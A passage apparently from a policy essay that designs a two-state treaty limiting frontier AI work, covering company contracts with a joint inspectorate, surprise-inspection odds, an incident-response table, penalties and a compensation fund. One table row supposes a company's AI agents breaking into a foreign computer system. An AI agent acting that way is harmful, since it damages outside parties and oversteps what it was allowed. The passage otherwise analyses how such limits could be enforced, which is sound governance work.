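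The two states sign a treaty, and each passes a law that makes the limit binding on companies at home, as members of the chemical weapons treaty do. Each company also signs a contract with a joint inspectorate, as seabed miners do with the International Seabed Authority, and its home state signs as sponsor. The company pays a deposit, accepts inspection and promises to report incidents. The contract stays in force if the company moves abroad, and any buyer of the company must take it on. The companies make no promises to one another, which reduces the problem with competition law.

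Inspection teams have one member from each state and a leader from a third country. They report only whether a laboratory has kept to the limit, so that neither side learns the other's technical secrets. Suppose each state has one government laboratory as well as its three companies, eight sites in all. If inspectors pay surprise visits to four random sites a month, each site has a 50 per cent chance of a visit. If they recognise a breach 70 per cent of the time, a violation that lasts three months has about a 73 per cent chance of discovery. With one visit a month, the chance falls to about 24 per cent. The penalty would then have to be three times as large to deter cheating, by the arithmetic of the earlier race between two companies.

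| Event | Who finds it | Who must act | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in A uses a new model too early | The joint inspectors | A, within 72 hours | The company stops and loses its deposit. B's companies stay bound |
| A company's agents break into a foreign system | The company, from its own records | The company, within 72 hours of learning of it | It tells both governments and pays for the damage |
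| A does not stop its company | The inspectors, when the deadline passes | A panel of arbitrators, within 14 days | B may let its own companies take the same step, and A loses the use of chips held abroad |
| A breaks the limit in its own laboratory, or orders a company to | The inspectors | The same panel | The same penalties for A. A company that reports the order keeps its deposit |

The design treats a company's breach separately from a state's. If state A responds to its company's breach in time, it has done its duty and state B has no right to retaliate, so one reckless company cannot bring down the whole agreement. This rule follows the seabed opinion and has the same gap, because a bankrupt company might leave its victims unpaid. A fund could cover them. If each of the six companies paid in $100 million, the fund would hold $600 million, enough to compensate a hacked agency but not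 the victims of a catastrophe.

Other countries could join only the part on incidents, which would suit those without frontier companies. If Australia had joined, OpenAI would have had to write to it by 15 August instead of 10 September. OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to notice the breach, unless the contract had also required companies to search their records regularly.

The penalties for states are weaker than those for companies. B can match a breach, but that may start the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. The country that hosts the chips must also be willing to anger a great power. A's deadline and the panel together take 17 days. If research ran four times as fast as it does now, that would be enough time for more than two months of progress at today's pace.

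The contracts also cannot protect a company from its own government. An American company might not be free to tell inspectors about a secret government order to break the limit, and a Chinese company would probably say nothing, so inspectors could not rely on companies to report their governments.

The 72-hour deadline works only if A can make its company stop. In June, Washington used export rules to get a model off the market within hours, but it has no comparable, tested power over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, which is where the 60-day limit would apply.
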